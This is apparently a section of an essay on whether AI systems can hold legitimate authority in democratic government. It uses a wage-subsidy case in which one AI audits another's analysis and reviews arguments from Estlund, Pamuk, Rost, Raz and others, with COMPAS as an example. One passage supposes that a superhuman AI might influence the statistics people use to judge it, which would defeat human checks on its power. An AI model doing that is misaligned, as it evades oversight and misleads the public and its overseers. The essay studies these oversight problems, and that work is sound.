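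The economist Bryan Caplan argued in Cato Unbound's *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006) that "because I know best", if accurate, is a better answer than "because there are more of us". He has a point about majorities, which can be both ignorant and unfair. But when an AI system says it knows best, citizens may be unable to tell whether it does.

Estlund thinks reliability matters too. If only fairness mattered, a government could decide by tossing a coin. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict people should respect even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to reach the truth. On this view, a well-tested audit could strengthen the authority of a parliament that consulted it before voting, though the authority would still belong to the parliamentary procedure.

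In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to rule by experts don't apply to rule by AI. Donahue objects instead that AI rule would deprive people of the chance to achieve anything morally worthwhile together. This objection would remain even if the AI never made mistakes, so better testing of System B would not answer it.

### What citizens must be able to assess

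*Artificial intelligence and democratic legitimacy* presents an influential theory on which officials' decisions are legitimate only if they serve the lawmakers' ends and rest on reasons that the public can access, so accuracy alone doesn't make them legitimate. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, agrees that opacity makes even accurate AI less legitimate, but doesn't require an explanation of every output. In Abiri's view, the public needs to understand the rules that govern the system, and credible substitutes for reasons may be enough.

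Publishing everything about the two systems could shift power to the people who can understand it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk warns that technical disclosure mostly empowers AI experts from private companies, who become intermediaries that the public can't hold to account. Pamuk wants governments to justify the whole system instead, in terms people can contest, including who benefits and who bears the costs. For the wage subsidy, the ministry could publish how often the audit accepts flawed analyses, who supplied each system, and why it thinks 50,000 a year is worth paying for each additional worker. Citizens could debate all of these without reading the analysis.

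In *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, Rost (2026) asks what happens when an AI with binding authority is far more capable than any human institution. Rost argues that theories of legitimate government have always assumed cognitive comparability, meaning that rulers and ruled have roughly similar minds. Reasoning can be inaccessible because someone hides it or because nobody has the tools to read it. In 2016, for example, the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, although its developer kept its workings secret. People could have understood COMPAS if they had been allowed to see how it worked, but they might see all of a superhuman AI's reasoning and still be unable to follow it.

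The public may not need to understand the reasons. The philosopher Joseph Raz held that an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do, and that people can judge this from its record. Rost considers this the most promising defence of AI authority, but points out that judging a record means comparing it with what would have happened otherwise. That comparison is already difficult for the wage subsidy. A superhuman AI might also influence the statistics people use to judge it.

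Rost also argues that the usual checks on power would fail together. Legislators who can't follow a central bank's reasoning can still look at inflation, question its officials and replace them. With a much more capable AI, all these checks would depend on the same ability to judge its performance, so they could all miss the same errors.

This argument is stronger for forecasts than for proofs, because a verifier can check a proof without having anything like the prover's abilities. To the objection that an AI humans can't understand is bound to fail standards taken from democratic theory, Rost replies that applying the same standards to existing institutions gives mixed results. This shows that not everything fails the standards, but humans run all of those institutions, so it doesn't show that legitimate government requires comparable minds.

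A ministry could avoid some of these problems by treating the audit as advice. The Wisconsin court did this with COMPAS, letting it inform sentences but not determine them. Rost doubts that the distinction would hold with a very large gap in ability, because judges can reject a program's advice only if they can still form their own judgement. Ministers who couldn't tell when the audit was wrong would have little basis for rejecting it, even if the law said the decision was theirs.

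### Letting opponents choose the critic

Parliament could let the opposition choose System B, much as defendants choose their own lawyers. A party that dislikes the subsidy has good reason to look for flaws in the case for it, and its supporters would have less reason to suspect that the contest was rigged. But the party might choose another company's leading model, which could share many of System A's errors. The arrangement would increase public trust in the audit more than it would improve the audit's reliability. Someone independent of both parties would still need to test how often the two systems miss the same flaws.
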